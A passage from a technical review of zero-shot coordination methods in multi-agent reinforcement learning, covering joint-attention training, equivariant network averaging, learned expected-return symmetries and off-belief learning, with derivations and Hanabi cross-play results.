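These agents also interpreted people's clues well. Ten students gave clues in 150 games and then guessed from each other's clues, without being told how they had done. The students succeeded 75 per cent of the time. With the same clues, agents from the similarity group succeeded 77 per cent of the time, and ordinary self-play agents did barely better than chance.

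Relabelling destroys resemblance between cards when that resemblance depends on their order. In another version of the game, each player holds three cards numbered from 0 to 19. Ma and colleagues encoded the numbers so that the network could tell which were close together. With this encoding, agents in some runs learned to sort both hands and match the cards in order. If the hinter held 1, 2 and 3 and the guesser held 2, 3 and 4, a clue of 1 meant 2, a clue of 2 meant 3 and a clue of 3 meant 4. These agents scored 0.92 with each other, and agents from other runs, which matched the cards in reverse order, scored 0.93.

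The reward in this game depends only on whether the guess has the same number as the target, so every renaming of the 20 numbers is a symmetry. If a designer used all these renamings, other-play would scramble the numerical order and make both rules useless. In the about 63 per cent of deals where the two hands have no number in common, a guesser with three different numbers could then do no better than pick one at random.

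A designer could leave the number permutations off the list, but then training could still produce other arbitrary codes based on numbers. The designer would also have to expect the partner to find the order of the numbers as natural as people do, which is much like relying on a focal point. Even that would not settle whether to match in order or in reverse.

### When equivariance leaves nothing to coordinate on

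*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* introduces the Card Alignment Game, in which agents have no such resemblance to use. Two players see five cards of different colours. They each point at a card in each of seven rounds, and then each privately chooses one. They earn a reward of 1 if they choose the same card and 0 otherwise. Positions and colours are both interchangeable, and other-play shuffles them separately for each player.

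The players cannot see each other point. Under other-play, each player's final choice is therefore equally likely to be any of the five cards and is independent of the partner's choice. Every policy scores 0.2, so training cannot raise the score. Ordinary self-play agents learn to choose a particular colour or position and succeed every time with their own partners, but their cross-play score is also at chance.

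Suppose instead that the players could see each other point. They could start by pointing at random. If they chose different cards, each could keep choosing at random between those two until they agreed, then stay with that card. They would fail only if they disagreed in the first round and in all seven after it, and the probability of that is $0.8 \times (1/2)^7$, or less than 1 per cent. Equivariant strangers can therefore solve the problem easily if they can observe each other, but in the original game they lack this information about their partner.

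The researchers supplied this information through a method called Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming (MATE), which they built on other-play. It takes its idea from human joint attention, in which two people look at the same thing and know that they are doing so. Each agent's network has an attention map that records how strongly it is concentrating on each part of the image. MATE uses the maps in three steps:

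1. At each step, an agent receives its partner's previous attention map as part of its own observation. The program translates the map into the agent's own labels by undoing the partner's relabelling and applying the agent's.
2. During training, an object detector identifies the objects that matter for the task, which in this game are the five cards. The program adds up the attention that falls on each object.
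3. An extra training loss rewards the agent for attending to the objects that its partner is about to attend to.

If $p^i_t(e)$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention on object $e$ at time $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MATE}} = -\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{e} q^j_t(e)\,\log p^i_t(e),$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and $j$ is the partner of agent $i$. The target $q^j_t(e)$ gives more weight to objects that the partner will attend to sooner. In the card game, each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9. If the partner attends to one card now and another two steps later, their weights are 1 and 0.81, which become about 0.55 and 0.45 after scaling them to add up to 1. The program adds this loss to the usual IPPO loss.

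MATE scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play, averaged over 48 seeds. The attention maps of agents from separate runs gradually converged on the same card, which both agents then chose. The researchers also removed each part of the method in turn and compared the results with other approaches:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IPPO | Perfect | Chance |
| Other-play | Chance | Chance |
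| MATE | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| MATE without other-play | Perfect | Chance |
| MATE without the partner's attention map | Chance | Chance |
| Earlier joint-attention reward | Perfect | Chance |

Removing the loss that ties attention to objects also left agents performing at chance, even though they could still see their partner's attention maps. In principle, they could have used these maps to point at cards, but training did not find that solution. The loss therefore seems to matter mainly because it makes a usable signal easier to learn.

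Lee and colleagues' earlier joint-attention method rewards agents for having similar attention maps but does not relabel their observations. Agents that train together can earn this reward by always looking at the same arbitrary place. Varying the reward's weight over three orders of magnitude did not improve cross-play.

High-entropy training also failed in this game. Cross-play scores never rose above chance, even when the researchers raised IPPO's entropy coefficient to 100,000. This is expected, because high entropy discourages agents from favouring particular cards but gives them no information about their partner.

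MATE brought smaller gains in games where agents could already coordinate somewhat. In Level-Based Foraging, it scored 0.460 in self-play and 0.446 in cross-play, the best result on both measures. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, it scored 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 125.3 for the best high-entropy setting and 116.8 for other-play. The two lower scores have statistical errors of 14.4 and 10.9 points, so the ranking is uncertain. The agents' views overlapped for only about 262 of the 400 steps, by 11 cells on average, which limited how much they could learn from each other's attention.

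The method also requires more from designers than other-play does. They need a reliable object detector during training, so they must agree, at least roughly, on which objects matter. The agents must also share attention maps throughout the game, in a form both can read. The researchers tested MATE only with other MATE agents. A human partner has no such map to share, so a robot would need another way to tell what the person was looking at.

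## Symmetry built into the network and symmetries learned from returns

With other-play, a network has to learn from many relabelled examples that red and blue are interchangeable, and the designer has to know this before training starts. Researchers have tried to remove both requirements. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) presents a network with known symmetries built in. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes a method that finds relabellings by trial and error and then uses them in other-play.

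### Averaging a network over the group

Let $G$ be the group of symmetries and $f$ a network that reads an agent's history $h$ and outputs a number for every action. Muglich and colleagues make the network equivariant in four steps:

1. Relabel the history with a symmetry $g$.
2. Run the network on the relabelled history.
3. Translate the output back into the original labels.
4. Do this for every symmetry in the group and average the results.

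As a formula, the averaged network is

$$S(f)(h) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} f(g(h)).$$

Suppose a game has only two colours, and the original network plays its first card with probability 0.9 after a red hint and 0.3 after a blue one. After a red hint, the averaged network runs the original network on both a red hint and a blue hint and averages the two probabilities to get 0.6. It also gets 0.6 after a blue hint, because it averages the same two numbers. Step 3 changes nothing in this example because playing the first card involves no colour. If the action were a colour hint, step 3 would swap the colours back.

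To see that this works for any group, relabel the history by a symmetry $k$ and write $m$ for the combination $gk$. Then $g^{-1} = k m^{-1}$, and $m$ runs through the whole group as $g$ does, so

$$S(f)(k(h)) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g} g^{-1} f(gk(h)) = k\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{m} m^{-1} f(m(h)) = k\,S(f)(h).$$

Relabelling the input therefore relabels the output in the same way. As in other-play's proof, the symmetries must form a group, because otherwise $m$ might not be in the set.

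Averaging leaves an already equivariant network unchanged, because every term in the average is the same. The averaged network can therefore still represent every equivariant policy that the original architecture could.

In the first published version of the paper, Muglich and colleagues also proved that averaging makes two policies identical if one is a relabelled version of the other. They later corrected an error in their definition of a relabelled policy and dropped this result. It still holds under the correct definition, because relabelling a policy before averaging only changes the order of the terms in the average.

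Equivariance doesn't guarantee good play, since a policy that acts completely at random is also equivariant. In the cat-and-dog game, revealing the animal and naming it earns 7. If Alice and Bob have instead learned a code for the light, averaging their action probabilities makes Alice set the light at random and Bob guess at random. They then score 0 on average, the same as agents from separate runs. Training an equivariant network from the start could find the better solution, but averaging afterwards can't, because neither code involves revealing the animal.

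Agents that choose the action with the highest value also have to break ties at random. After averaging, "on" and "off" have equal values for Alice, and a program that settles ties by taking the first action on its list would bring back an arbitrary convention.

### What happens to the network's memory

The Hanabi agents use a recurrent network, so every relabelled copy also produces a new memory state. Muglich and colleagues average these states at each step and pass the average to every copy at the next. They also tried a simpler rule, which passes on only the memory from the copy with the original labels. One group of agents scored 13.62 in cross-play with averaging and 13.32 with the simpler rule, a difference well within the statistical error.

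The paper claims that the network is equivariant whichever rule it uses. This is true of a single step if the memory stays the same, but the simpler rule can fail over a whole episode. For example, an agent might remember whether an earlier hint was red and play its first card if so. If the current observation contains no colours, relabelling it has no effect, so the agent still treats red differently from blue.

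Averaging the memory prevents this, since a red hint and a blue hint then change the memory in the same way. But it also erases information that strangers could safely use. In the two-round lever game, the averaged memory cannot record which lever the agent pulled, so the agent can repeat its choice only if the current observation shows it. Harsanyi and Selten's definition, which allows a separate renaming in each round, causes much the same loss. The loss probably does less harm in Hanabi, where the standard observation lists what the hints have revealed about each card.

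A third option would be to give each relabelled copy its own memory for the whole episode. The proof above then covers complete histories and the agent forgets nothing, but the program has to store one memory per symmetry.

### Large groups and agents that are already trained

Full averaging needs one run of the network per symmetry for every decision. That means 120 runs in Hanabi, and a game with ten interchangeable colours would need over 3.6 million. The runs can take place in parallel, but training this way soon becomes too expensive. Muglich and colleagues suggest two cheaper procedures:

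- During training, relabel each example with one symmetry drawn at random. Average over the group only when the agent is deployed.
- Train the agent by any method, with or without relabelling, and average over the group when it is deployed.

A designer can apply averaging to an agent that someone else has already trained, because averaging uses only the network's outputs and the list of symmetries and never changes the weights.

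Designers can also use a smaller group. For Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues arranged the five colours in a circle and used its five rotations, which move every colour the same number of places. They also tried a group of ten that adds the circle's reflections. Even the five rotations can turn red into any other colour, so an agent can't give one colour a special meaning. However, an agent could still learn a rule about a colour and the next one round the circle under the five rotations, or a rule about neighbouring colours under the group of ten. Agents whose designers ordered the colours differently could therefore learn incompatible rules.

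### Results against other-play in Hanabi

Muglich and colleagues first tested the procedure that relabels during training. They trained ten agents with each of the two smaller groups and compared them with the 12 other-play agents of Hu and colleagues, which had trained with all 120 permutations. In cross-play, the other-play agents averaged 15.32 points, the agents with five symmetries 15.45, and those with ten 16.08. The share of games in which the players lost all their lives, which count as 0 here, was 30.8 per cent with other-play, 24.3 per cent with five symmetries and 19.7 per cent with ten.

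The largest gain in score is 0.76 points, and the two mean scores being compared have statistical errors of 0.65 and 0.42. The comparison is also confounded because the other-play agents came from four network architectures, while Muglich and colleagues used only one. Using a single architecture could have made their agents more compatible even without averaging.

The second procedure gives cleaner evidence because it compares the same agents before and after averaging. The table shows their cross-play scores. In independent Q-learning, each agent learns the value of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment.

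| Agents | Not averaged | Five symmetries | Ten symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

With ten symmetries, the improvement was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level for the first three kinds of agent, but only at the 10 per cent level for off-belief learning, which had little room to improve. One of the Q-learning agents had used the fourth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card. After averaging, the agent's replies to the different colours became more alike.

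SAD agents improved by only about a point and still lost all their lives in 82 per cent of games. Their codes treat each colour very differently, and averaging many conflicting instructions produces a nearly random choice. Test-time averaging helps most when an agent already plays similarly whatever the colours.

The other-play agents also improved, which Muglich and colleagues take as a sign that training on relabelled games had not made the agents fully equivariant. This is probably true, since a policy can maximise the other-play return and still break symmetries. But the improvement doesn't prove it, because sharing an averaged memory can change the behaviour of a recurrent agent that was already equivariant.

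The researchers also warn that average cross-play scores vary a lot between groups of agents. Even the batch size or the number of processors used for simulation can change them, so small differences between papers mean little.

### Recovering symmetries from trained policies

Averaging still requires a list of symmetries. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, pointed out that designers need only those of a game's symmetries that connect good but incompatible policies, and can look for them in the policies themselves.

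In their test game, a robot has to communicate one of several messages to a camera by moving to a square on a grid, and each step uses energy. The camera sees only the square where the robot stops, and has to guess the message from that. Some messages are more common than others, so agents that haven't trained together can work out a sensible code, with short moves for common messages and long moves for rare ones. But several squares are equally far from the robot's starting point. Self-play agents give each of these squares its own meaning, and another pair may assign the meanings differently.

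The algorithm, called QED, starts with no symmetries and repeats three steps:

1. It trains several joint policies that respect the relabellings found so far.
2. For every pair of these policies, it looks for a relabelling that makes the action probabilities of one match those of the other.
3. It adds the relabellings that give a close match to the list.

QED stops when the policies score almost as well in cross-play as in self-play. Bullard and colleagues report that it reached the single best policy for playing with strangers and did as well as other-play given the correct symmetries. But their game is far smaller than Hanabi, and the matching step assumes that separate runs produce near-copies of the same policy.

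### Preserving returns instead of rules

*Expected Return Symmetries* drops the requirement that policies match. A relabelling only has to turn good policies into equally good ones, even if it changes the rules of the game.

Good policies hardly ever visit some situations, so the definition has to specify how they behave there. It uses policies that choose better actions more often, according to

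$$\pi_i(a \mid h_i) = \frac{\exp(Q_i(h_i, a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q_i(h_i, b)/\alpha)},$$

where $Q_i(h_i, a)$ is the reward that agent $i$ can expect from action $a$ if everyone then follows $\pi$. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are. Let $\Pi^\alpha_*$ be the set of joint policies of this form with the highest self-play return. An expected return symmetry is a relabelling $\phi$ that keeps this set intact:

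$$\phi(\pi) \in \Pi^\alpha_* \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi^\alpha_*.$$

These relabellings form a group, which includes all the exact symmetries.

If the randomness instead made agents choose all inferior actions equally often, swapping two inferior actions would never change the return. In the cat-and-dog game, other-play would then treat revealing the animal and bailing out as interchangeable.

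In a small example from a revised version of the paper, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get a reward of 1 immediately. If both choose B, they get a reward of 1 on the next step. If they choose differently, they get nothing.

Swapping A and B is not an exact symmetry because it changes the first reward from 1 to 0. Renaming the states doesn't help, since the game always starts in the same one. But both ways of matching are worth 1 in total. If each player chooses A with probability $x$, then A is worth $x$ to the partner and B is worth $1 - x$, so the formula above requires

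$$x = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2x-1)/\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the solutions are about 0.979, 0.5 and 0.021. The first and last have a return of about 0.96, while the middle one has a return of only 0.5. Swapping A and B turns each of the two best policies into the other, so the swap is an expected return symmetry. If the players valued later rewards less, B would be worth less than A and the swap would no longer be an expected return symmetry.

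We can add a third action, C, which earns 0.8 if both players choose it. Ordinary other-play has no exact symmetry to use, so it reduces to self-play. Separate runs then settle on A or B by chance and average about 0.5 when paired. If the designer includes the swap of A and B among the symmetries, other-play chooses C and earns 0.8 with a partner it has not trained with.

Adding relabellings helps only as long as each one produces a partner that a sensible stranger might resemble. If designers allowed every rearrangement of policies, most training partners would play terribly, and the agent would learn the best response to a partner who acts at random.

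### The search for relabellings

The learning method needs no description of the rules. It only has to play episodes and see the rewards. In Hanabi, each designer does the following:

1. Train six self-play policies from different seeds, then freeze them.
2. Choose two of the 20 actions and swap them for both players.
3. Train a small network to alter the observations so that the frozen policies score well despite the swap.
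4. Repeat this for 64 randomly chosen swaps, and keep the 11 relabellings with the highest returns.
5. Train five new policies by other-play with these relabellings, and deploy the one that scores best in self-play.

Step 3 is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the algorithm updates the relabelling $\phi_\theta$ instead of the policies. If $\Pi'$ is the set of frozen policies, it maximises

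$$\frac{1}{|\Pi'|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi'} J(\phi_\theta(\pi)).$$

The frozen policies already score close to the maximum, so the relabelling with the highest return is also the one that lowers it least.

The relabellings found this way don't necessarily form a group, so the researchers repeat steps 2 to 4 with two terms added to the objective. One rewards a relabelling for still working when combined with those from the first round, and the other penalises it if applying it twice doesn't restore the original observation.

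A different search, used for Overcooked, takes policies from two separate runs and looks for a relabelling of one that lets it cooperate with the other. This search is not limited to swaps of two actions, but it works only if some of the policies are relabelled versions of each other.

### Gains over exact symmetries

The comparison with exact symmetries comes from Hanabi, where *Expected Return Symmetries* tested five agents per method. All of them learned with IPPO.

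| Training | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play, 120 colour permutations | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-play, 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The learned relabellings gave a cross-play score 13 points higher than the exact ones did and barely affected self-play. They can disrupt conventions that colour permutations do not change, such as codes based on ranks or card positions.

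The size of the gain depends partly on a weak baseline. Other-play scored 15.32 in the original experiment, which used a different learning algorithm, but only 8.61 here. Five agents also give only ten pairings. The best agent trained with learned relabellings still used a rank hint to mean "play your fifth card", and did so more consistently than the best agent trained with colour permutations. Some of the high cross-play score may therefore come from separate runs settling on the same convention, as Rainbow's did.

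The researchers also averaged the finished agents over the relabellings at test time. For agents trained with learned relabellings, this raised the median to 22.50 with exact colour permutations and to 22.25 with the learned ones. Self-play agents stayed near 0 with either. The researchers write that learned relabellings helped self-play agents more than exact ones did, but their table lists 0.10 for the learned relabellings and 0.14 for the exact ones.

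The results in Overcooked are much weaker. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, where a button reveals the recipe, self-play agents scored 162.33 with their own partners and 6.74 with others. Agents trained with learned relabellings scored 27.81 and 15.8. The gap almost closed, but mainly because the agents did much worse with their own partners. The cross-play gain was less than half the reward for one correct dish. The experiment did not include other-play with exact symmetries, so it doesn't show whether learned symmetries were any better.

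### Approximate relabellings and an incomplete search

Each learned relabelling lowers the return slightly, and the losses add up. Six Hanabi policies not used in the search scored 23.32 after one relabelling, 22.16 after two in a row and 20.94 after three. Policies of this kind normally score about 24. Without the second round of training, the scores were 22.88, 21.10 and 20.36.

Applying a relabelling twice should restore the original history, but the result differed from it by 16.7 per cent on average with the second round and 31.4 per cent without it. The proof that relabelling one partner is equivalent to relabelling both requires the relabellings to form an exact group, so the equivalence holds only approximately here. The errors seemed to matter little in Hanabi. Policies trained with the learned relabellings had an average other-play return of 23.59, and relabelling those policies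 lowered it only to 23.34.

The search is also far from complete. The researchers tried only 64 of the 190 ways to swap two of Hanabi's 20 actions. Ten of the 190 swaps exchange two colour hints, so a random sample of 64 includes between three and four of them on average. Combining swaps can produce further permutations, but the sample may still miss relabellings that matter. The researchers also found that the search depended heavily on its starting point, and they had to begin with a network that left every observation unchanged.

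The search results also depend on the frozen policies. If all six happen to use the same kind of convention, the data contain no evidence of the alternatives. Each designer trains a separate set of policies and learns a different list of relabellings from them, so two designers no longer maximise exactly the same objective. The Hanabi agents learned their lists separately and still cooperated well, but a harder game might expose larger differences.

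The searches also require considerable computation. Each of the 64 searches in the second round ran for 2.25 billion steps, or 144 billion steps per designer, before the final policies began training. A designer who can identify the colour permutations from the rules does not need to run these searches.

### Tasks where other methods are said to fail

*Expected Return Symmetries* claims that its method works in settings where off-belief learning and cognitive hierarchies both fail. Cognitive hierarchy methods start with a random partner and train each new level of agents to respond to the levels below.

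The example for off-belief learning is the two-round lever game with three levers, where a match earns 1 and a miss earns nothing. Other-play finds Haller and Crawford's solution, which guarantees a match in the second round and earns 4/3 in total on average.

Off-belief learning needs players to move in turn, so one player chooses first and the other chooses without seeing that choice. The second player assumes the hidden choice was random, which makes all three levers look equally good, even after a successful first round. Both players therefore choose at random and earn 2/3. Using this outcome as the new starting point changes nothing, because it is random too. A cognitive hierarchy that starts from random partners has the same problem.

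The failure is real, but overcoming it does not require learning the symmetries. All five agents in the experiment found exactly the six permutations of the levers, which are the game's exact symmetries, so ordinary other-play would have done just as well if given those permutations.

The example for cognitive hierarchies is a version of the cat-and-dog game with unequal rewards. Correctly naming a cat earns 10, correctly naming a dog earns 11, and a wrong guess loses 10. Turning the light on earns an extra 0.01. Alice can bail out for a reward of 1 or give up 5 to reveal the animal, and Bob can bail out for 0.5. The unequal rewards remove the exact symmetries, but both ways of using the light to signal the animal earn 10.505 on average, so self-play runs still split between them. With learned relabellings, agents chose to reveal the animal, which earns 5.5 on average.

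The paper reports that cognitive hierarchies always settle on bailing out for 1, but whether they do depends on how many levels they have and how much weight they give to random partners. The first level of training does lead Alice to bail out, because a random Bob names the right animal only one time in three even when he can see it, so she would waste the 5 points she gives up to reveal it. But a Bob who trains with a random Alice soon learns to name an animal he can see. An Alice who then trains with this Bob earns 5.5 by revealing the animal and only 1 by bailing out. If she expects a mixture of random and trained partners, she should reveal either animal once about 60 per cent of them are trained.

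Off-belief learning should also solve the cat-and-dog game, since Alice can expect Bob to use what he sees. The revised version removes this game and lists only the lever game as one where the other methods fail completely. The original example also had a technical flaw. Once agents explore, the 0.01 bonus slightly changes how often they choose each action, so the two codes are not exact relabellings of each other, although the difference is far too small to affect learning.

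Both versions add that the other methods are hard to apply in Overcooked, where the cooks move at the same time, but neither gives scores for those methods in that game. In Hanabi, the off-belief agents that Muglich and colleagues tested averaged 23.77 in cross-play, about two points more than agents trained with learned relabellings.

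## Off-belief learning and other methods based on beliefs about the partner

Other-play, equivariant networks and learned relabellings all treat arbitrary conventions as a problem with interchangeable labels. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) instead argue in *Off-Belief Learning* that conventions become fixed because agents learn to read hidden meaning into each other's past actions, and that an agent that stops doing this no longer needs them.

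When a partner in Hanabi hints that one of your cards is green, the rules guarantee its colour, but you have to infer from your partner's reasons for the hint whether you can also play it. Players can build further conventions on such inferences. For example, if you both expect a hinted card to be played at once, leaving it in your hand can signal that you have something more urgent to do.

Off-belief learning blocks these inferences during training. Each agent interprets past actions as if a fixed reference policy had taken them, but expects everyone to follow the new policy from now on. If the reference policy acts at random, a green hint means only that the card is green.

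This also removes codes that stay the same under every symmetry, such as using every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". A random player's colour hint reveals nothing about the fifth card except whether it has that colour, so an agent trained this way has no special reason to play it.

### Beliefs, values and the update

An agent chooses actions using its own history $h_i$, but its reward also depends on things it has not seen. Let $\tau$ be the full history of the game so far, including the hidden states and everything the partner saw. Given a reference policy $\rho$, the agent's belief is

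$$B_\rho(\tau \mid h_i) = P(\tau \mid h_i, \rho).$$

This is the probability that $\tau$ is what really happened, given what the agent has seen and the assumption that everyone has followed $\rho$.

The agent then values each action by combining this belief about the past with the new policy $\pi$ for the future:

$$Q^{\rho \to \pi}(a \mid h_i) = \sum_{\tau} B_\rho(\tau \mid h_i)\left[R(s, a) + \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau' \mid \tau, a)\, V^{\pi}(\tau')\right].$$

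Here $s$ is the current state, $\tau'$ is the history one step later, and $V^\pi(\tau')$ is the reward the agents can still expect if they all follow $\pi$ from there. The new policy chooses actions with higher values more often:

$$\pi(a \mid h_i) = \frac{\exp(Q^{\rho \to \pi}(a \mid h_i)/T)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q^{\rho \to \pi}(b \mid h_i)/T)}.$$

At a low temperature $T$, the agent almost always takes the best action.

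The partner will also interpret the agent's current action as if $\rho$ had chosen it. With a random reference policy, coded messages are therefore useless, but the agent can still benefit from revealing facts because the partner will make good use of them.

### Why a random reference policy gives a grounded policy

By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief in any full history that fits what it has seen is proportional to

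$$P(\text{chance events in } \tau)\,\prod_{t} \rho(a_t \mid h_{j,t}),$$

where the product covers the partner's past actions and $h_{j,t}$ is what the partner had seen at the time. If $\rho$ picks every action with the same probability whatever the partner has seen, the product is the same for every $\tau$ and cancels out. The belief then depends only on chance and on the agent's own observations, which is all that a grounded policy may use.

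The reference policy does not have to choose all actions with equal probability. One that discards half the time leads to the same beliefs, as long as its choices don't depend on private information. Hu and colleagues prove that any such reference policy gives an optimal grounded policy as $T$ approaches 0.

Hanabi does not quite meet this condition if the random player picks evenly among legal moves. Players cannot hint a colour or rank that is missing from their partner's hand, so the number of legal moves depends on cards that the partner can't see. The random player is therefore slightly more likely to make any given discard when the partner's hand has few different colours and ranks. This shifts the partner's beliefs slightly, but in the same direction in every training run, so it does not lead to incompatible codes.

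### Why separate runs should reach the same policy

In self-play, Alice's signals and Bob's interpretations of them depend on each other, so the code they learn in a given run depends on chance. Off-belief learning removes this mutual dependence by basing Bob's interpretations on a reference policy that the designers fix before training.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last move, the belief is already fixed and there are no later moves to consider, so each action has exactly one value, and the formula for $\pi$ turns these values into one set of probabilities. The player who moves before that knows how the last player will respond, so the values on that move are fixed too. Repeating this step back to the first move determines the whole policy. Two designers who calculate the policy separately get the same result, so their agents score as well with each other as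 with their own partners.

The same argument explains why designers don't need a list of symmetries. A uniformly random reference policy stays the same under any relabelling. If a symmetry changed the learned policy, the relabelled version would therefore be a second solution to the same equations. The equations have only one solution, so the learned policy must be equivariant.

This result holds under several conditions:

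- All designers use the same reference policy and the same temperature. The temperature must be above 0 so that equally good actions get equal probability. An agent that always took one best action could break ties differently in each run.
- The game has a maximum length, because otherwise there is no last move to start from.
- Only one player acts at a time. If two players choose between two equally good levers at the same moment, neither choice is in the other's past, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play.
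- The designers calculate beliefs and values exactly.

Designers can turn a simultaneous move into two separate moves by hiding the first player's choice until the second has chosen. They then have to agree on who goes first, since the order can affect the learned policy.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the new policy is almost never worse than the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\rho) - t_{\max}T/e,$$

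where $t_{\max}$ is the maximum number of steps and $e$ is about 2.718. To see why, start with everyone following $\rho$ and switch to $\pi$ on the last move only. The belief is correct in this case, because $\rho$ really did produce the history, so the switch can cost only the small loss from random choices. Switching on the move before is safe for the same reason, and so on back to the start. With 80 steps and a temperature of 0.01, the total loss is at most about 0.3 points.

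### The cat-or-dog game

The original cat-or-dog game has slightly different payoffs from Forkel and colleagues' version. Alice sees whether the pet is a cat or a dog. She can leave a light off, turn it on, end the game for a reward of 1, or remove a barrier, at a loss of 5, so that Bob can see the pet too. Unless Alice has ended the game, Bob can take a reward of 0.5 or name the pet, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

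Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play. All of them learned to use the light as a code and earned 10 with their own partners. When the researchers mixed the pairs, about half of the combinations earned 10 and the rest lost 10.

They did not run other-play on this game. Half of the symmetries reverse Bob's reading of the light, as in Forkel and colleagues' version, so a code that uses the light averages 0 under other-play. Removing the barrier and naming the pet earns −5 + 10 = 5 under every symmetry, so other-play favours doing that.

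Off-belief learning finds the same policy by having Bob assume that Alice acted at random. A random Alice turns on the light equally often for a cat and a dog, so whether the light is on or off, Bob still thinks each pet is 50 per cent likely. Naming a pet is then worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5 instead. If he can see the pet, he names it and earns 10. Alice expects Bob to act this way, so for her the light is worth 0.5, the safe reward is worth 1 and removing the barrier is worth 5.

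| Method | What the players do | Own partner | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Alice uses the light as a code | 10 | About 0 |
| Other-play (calculated) | Alice removes the barrier | 5 | 5 |
| Off-belief learning | Alice removes the barrier | 5 | 5 |

If slightly unequal rewards broke the game's symmetries, other-play would reduce to self-play, but agents trained with off-belief learning would still remove the barrier.

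### How conventions return level by level

A grounded policy misses useful information because sensible partners don't choose their hints at random. Designers can restore some inference by repeating off-belief learning with the learned policy as the new reference. Training with a random reference gives level 1, training with level 1 as the reference gives level 2, and so on.

A level 2 agent assumes that its partner has acted sensibly on the facts it had. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it.

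In Hanabi, a level 1 agent first hints either a playable card's colour or its rank, depending on which is more likely to let the partner identify a playable card. At level 2, agents learn to read this choice as a signal about the card, and higher levels develop the convention further. In principle, these conventions appear in the same order in every run, because each level has only one solution given the level below.

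The hierarchy resembles Rational Speech Acts, a model of human communication. That model begins with a listener who takes words literally, then adds speakers and listeners who reason about each other.

The policy at a single level may not be an equilibrium, because a level 1 agent could do better with a level 1 partner if it noticed that the partner's hints were not random. But if repeating the process stops changing the policy, the result is close to an equilibrium, because the agents' assumption about past actions has become true.

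### Training and scores in Hanabi

Exact beliefs are too expensive to calculate in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues instead trained a recurrent network on games played by the reference policy to predict a player's own five cards, one at a time from oldest to newest. While training the new policy, the program then does the following at each turn:

1. The agent chooses an action in the real game.
2. The belief model draws a hand that the agent could be holding if the reference policy had made the earlier moves.
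3. The program makes a copy of the game with this imagined hand and takes the agent's action there. The partner replies in the copy, using the new policy.
4. The agent learns from the rewards in the copy and from the estimated value of its next turn there. The real game then continues.

The simpler approach of letting the reference policy play the first part of each game and the new policy play the rest would make training very slow, because random players seldom reach the positions that good players do. Giving an ordinary self-play agent the grounded beliefs as an extra input would not prevent it from learning codes.

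The researchers did five training runs per method. They also trained other-play agents with the same network design and the auxiliary task from the 2020 experiment. A team that loses all its lives scores 0 here.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
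| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Level 1 shows that players can score about 21 out of 25 points in Hanabi without conventions. The level 1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. For another 28 per cent they knew only the rank, which was often enough because the card was safe to play in any remaining colour. Hints are scarce, so late in the game the agents sometimes risked a spare life by playing a card they knew nothing about.

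Higher levels recover about three points through conventions, and separate runs mostly learn compatible conventions. The gap between self-play and cross-play grows from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4, so small differences between runs seem to build up, but it is still well below the 2.37 points for other-play. Off-belief learning had an even larger advantage over other-play with three players, scoring 23.02 in cross-play at level 4 compared with 17.36 for other-play.

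Forkel and colleagues have since re-implemented the method and report that ordinary IPPO with a high entropy coefficient achieves better cross-play scores in Hanabi.

### K-level reasoning and cognitive hierarchies

Off-belief learning builds on two older ideas from behavioural game theory, which also start with a random player. In k-level reasoning, the player at each higher level learns the best response to the player one level below. In a cognitive hierarchy, the player at each higher level learns the best response to a mixture of the players at all lower levels.

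Both schemes differ from off-belief learning in what they assume about the future. A level 1 player in either one expects its partner to keep acting at random, so it has little reason to share information. This is why a level 1 Alice takes the safe reward in the cat-or-dog game.

In Hanabi, level 1 agents trained by k-level reasoning score at most about 4.6 points in cross-play, while level 1 agents trained by off-belief learning score 20.85. Even in a game with no hidden information, a cognitive hierarchy may need as many levels as the game has moves to find the best policy. Off-belief learning can find it at level 1, because there is nothing to infer from past actions.

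When Hu and colleagues ran a cognitive hierarchy on the cat-or-dog game, the higher levels learned arbitrary codes for the light. Exact best responses should not produce such codes, since only random players at the lower levels use the light. The codes probably came from small learning errors.

While developing other-play, Hu and colleagues had already tried both ideas in Hanabi, with poor results. Their cognitive hierarchy never scored above 2.48 in cross-play over five levels. K-level reasoning reached 6.87 at level 9, but levels 6, 8 and 10 each averaged only about 2. Training the levels one after another also took several days.

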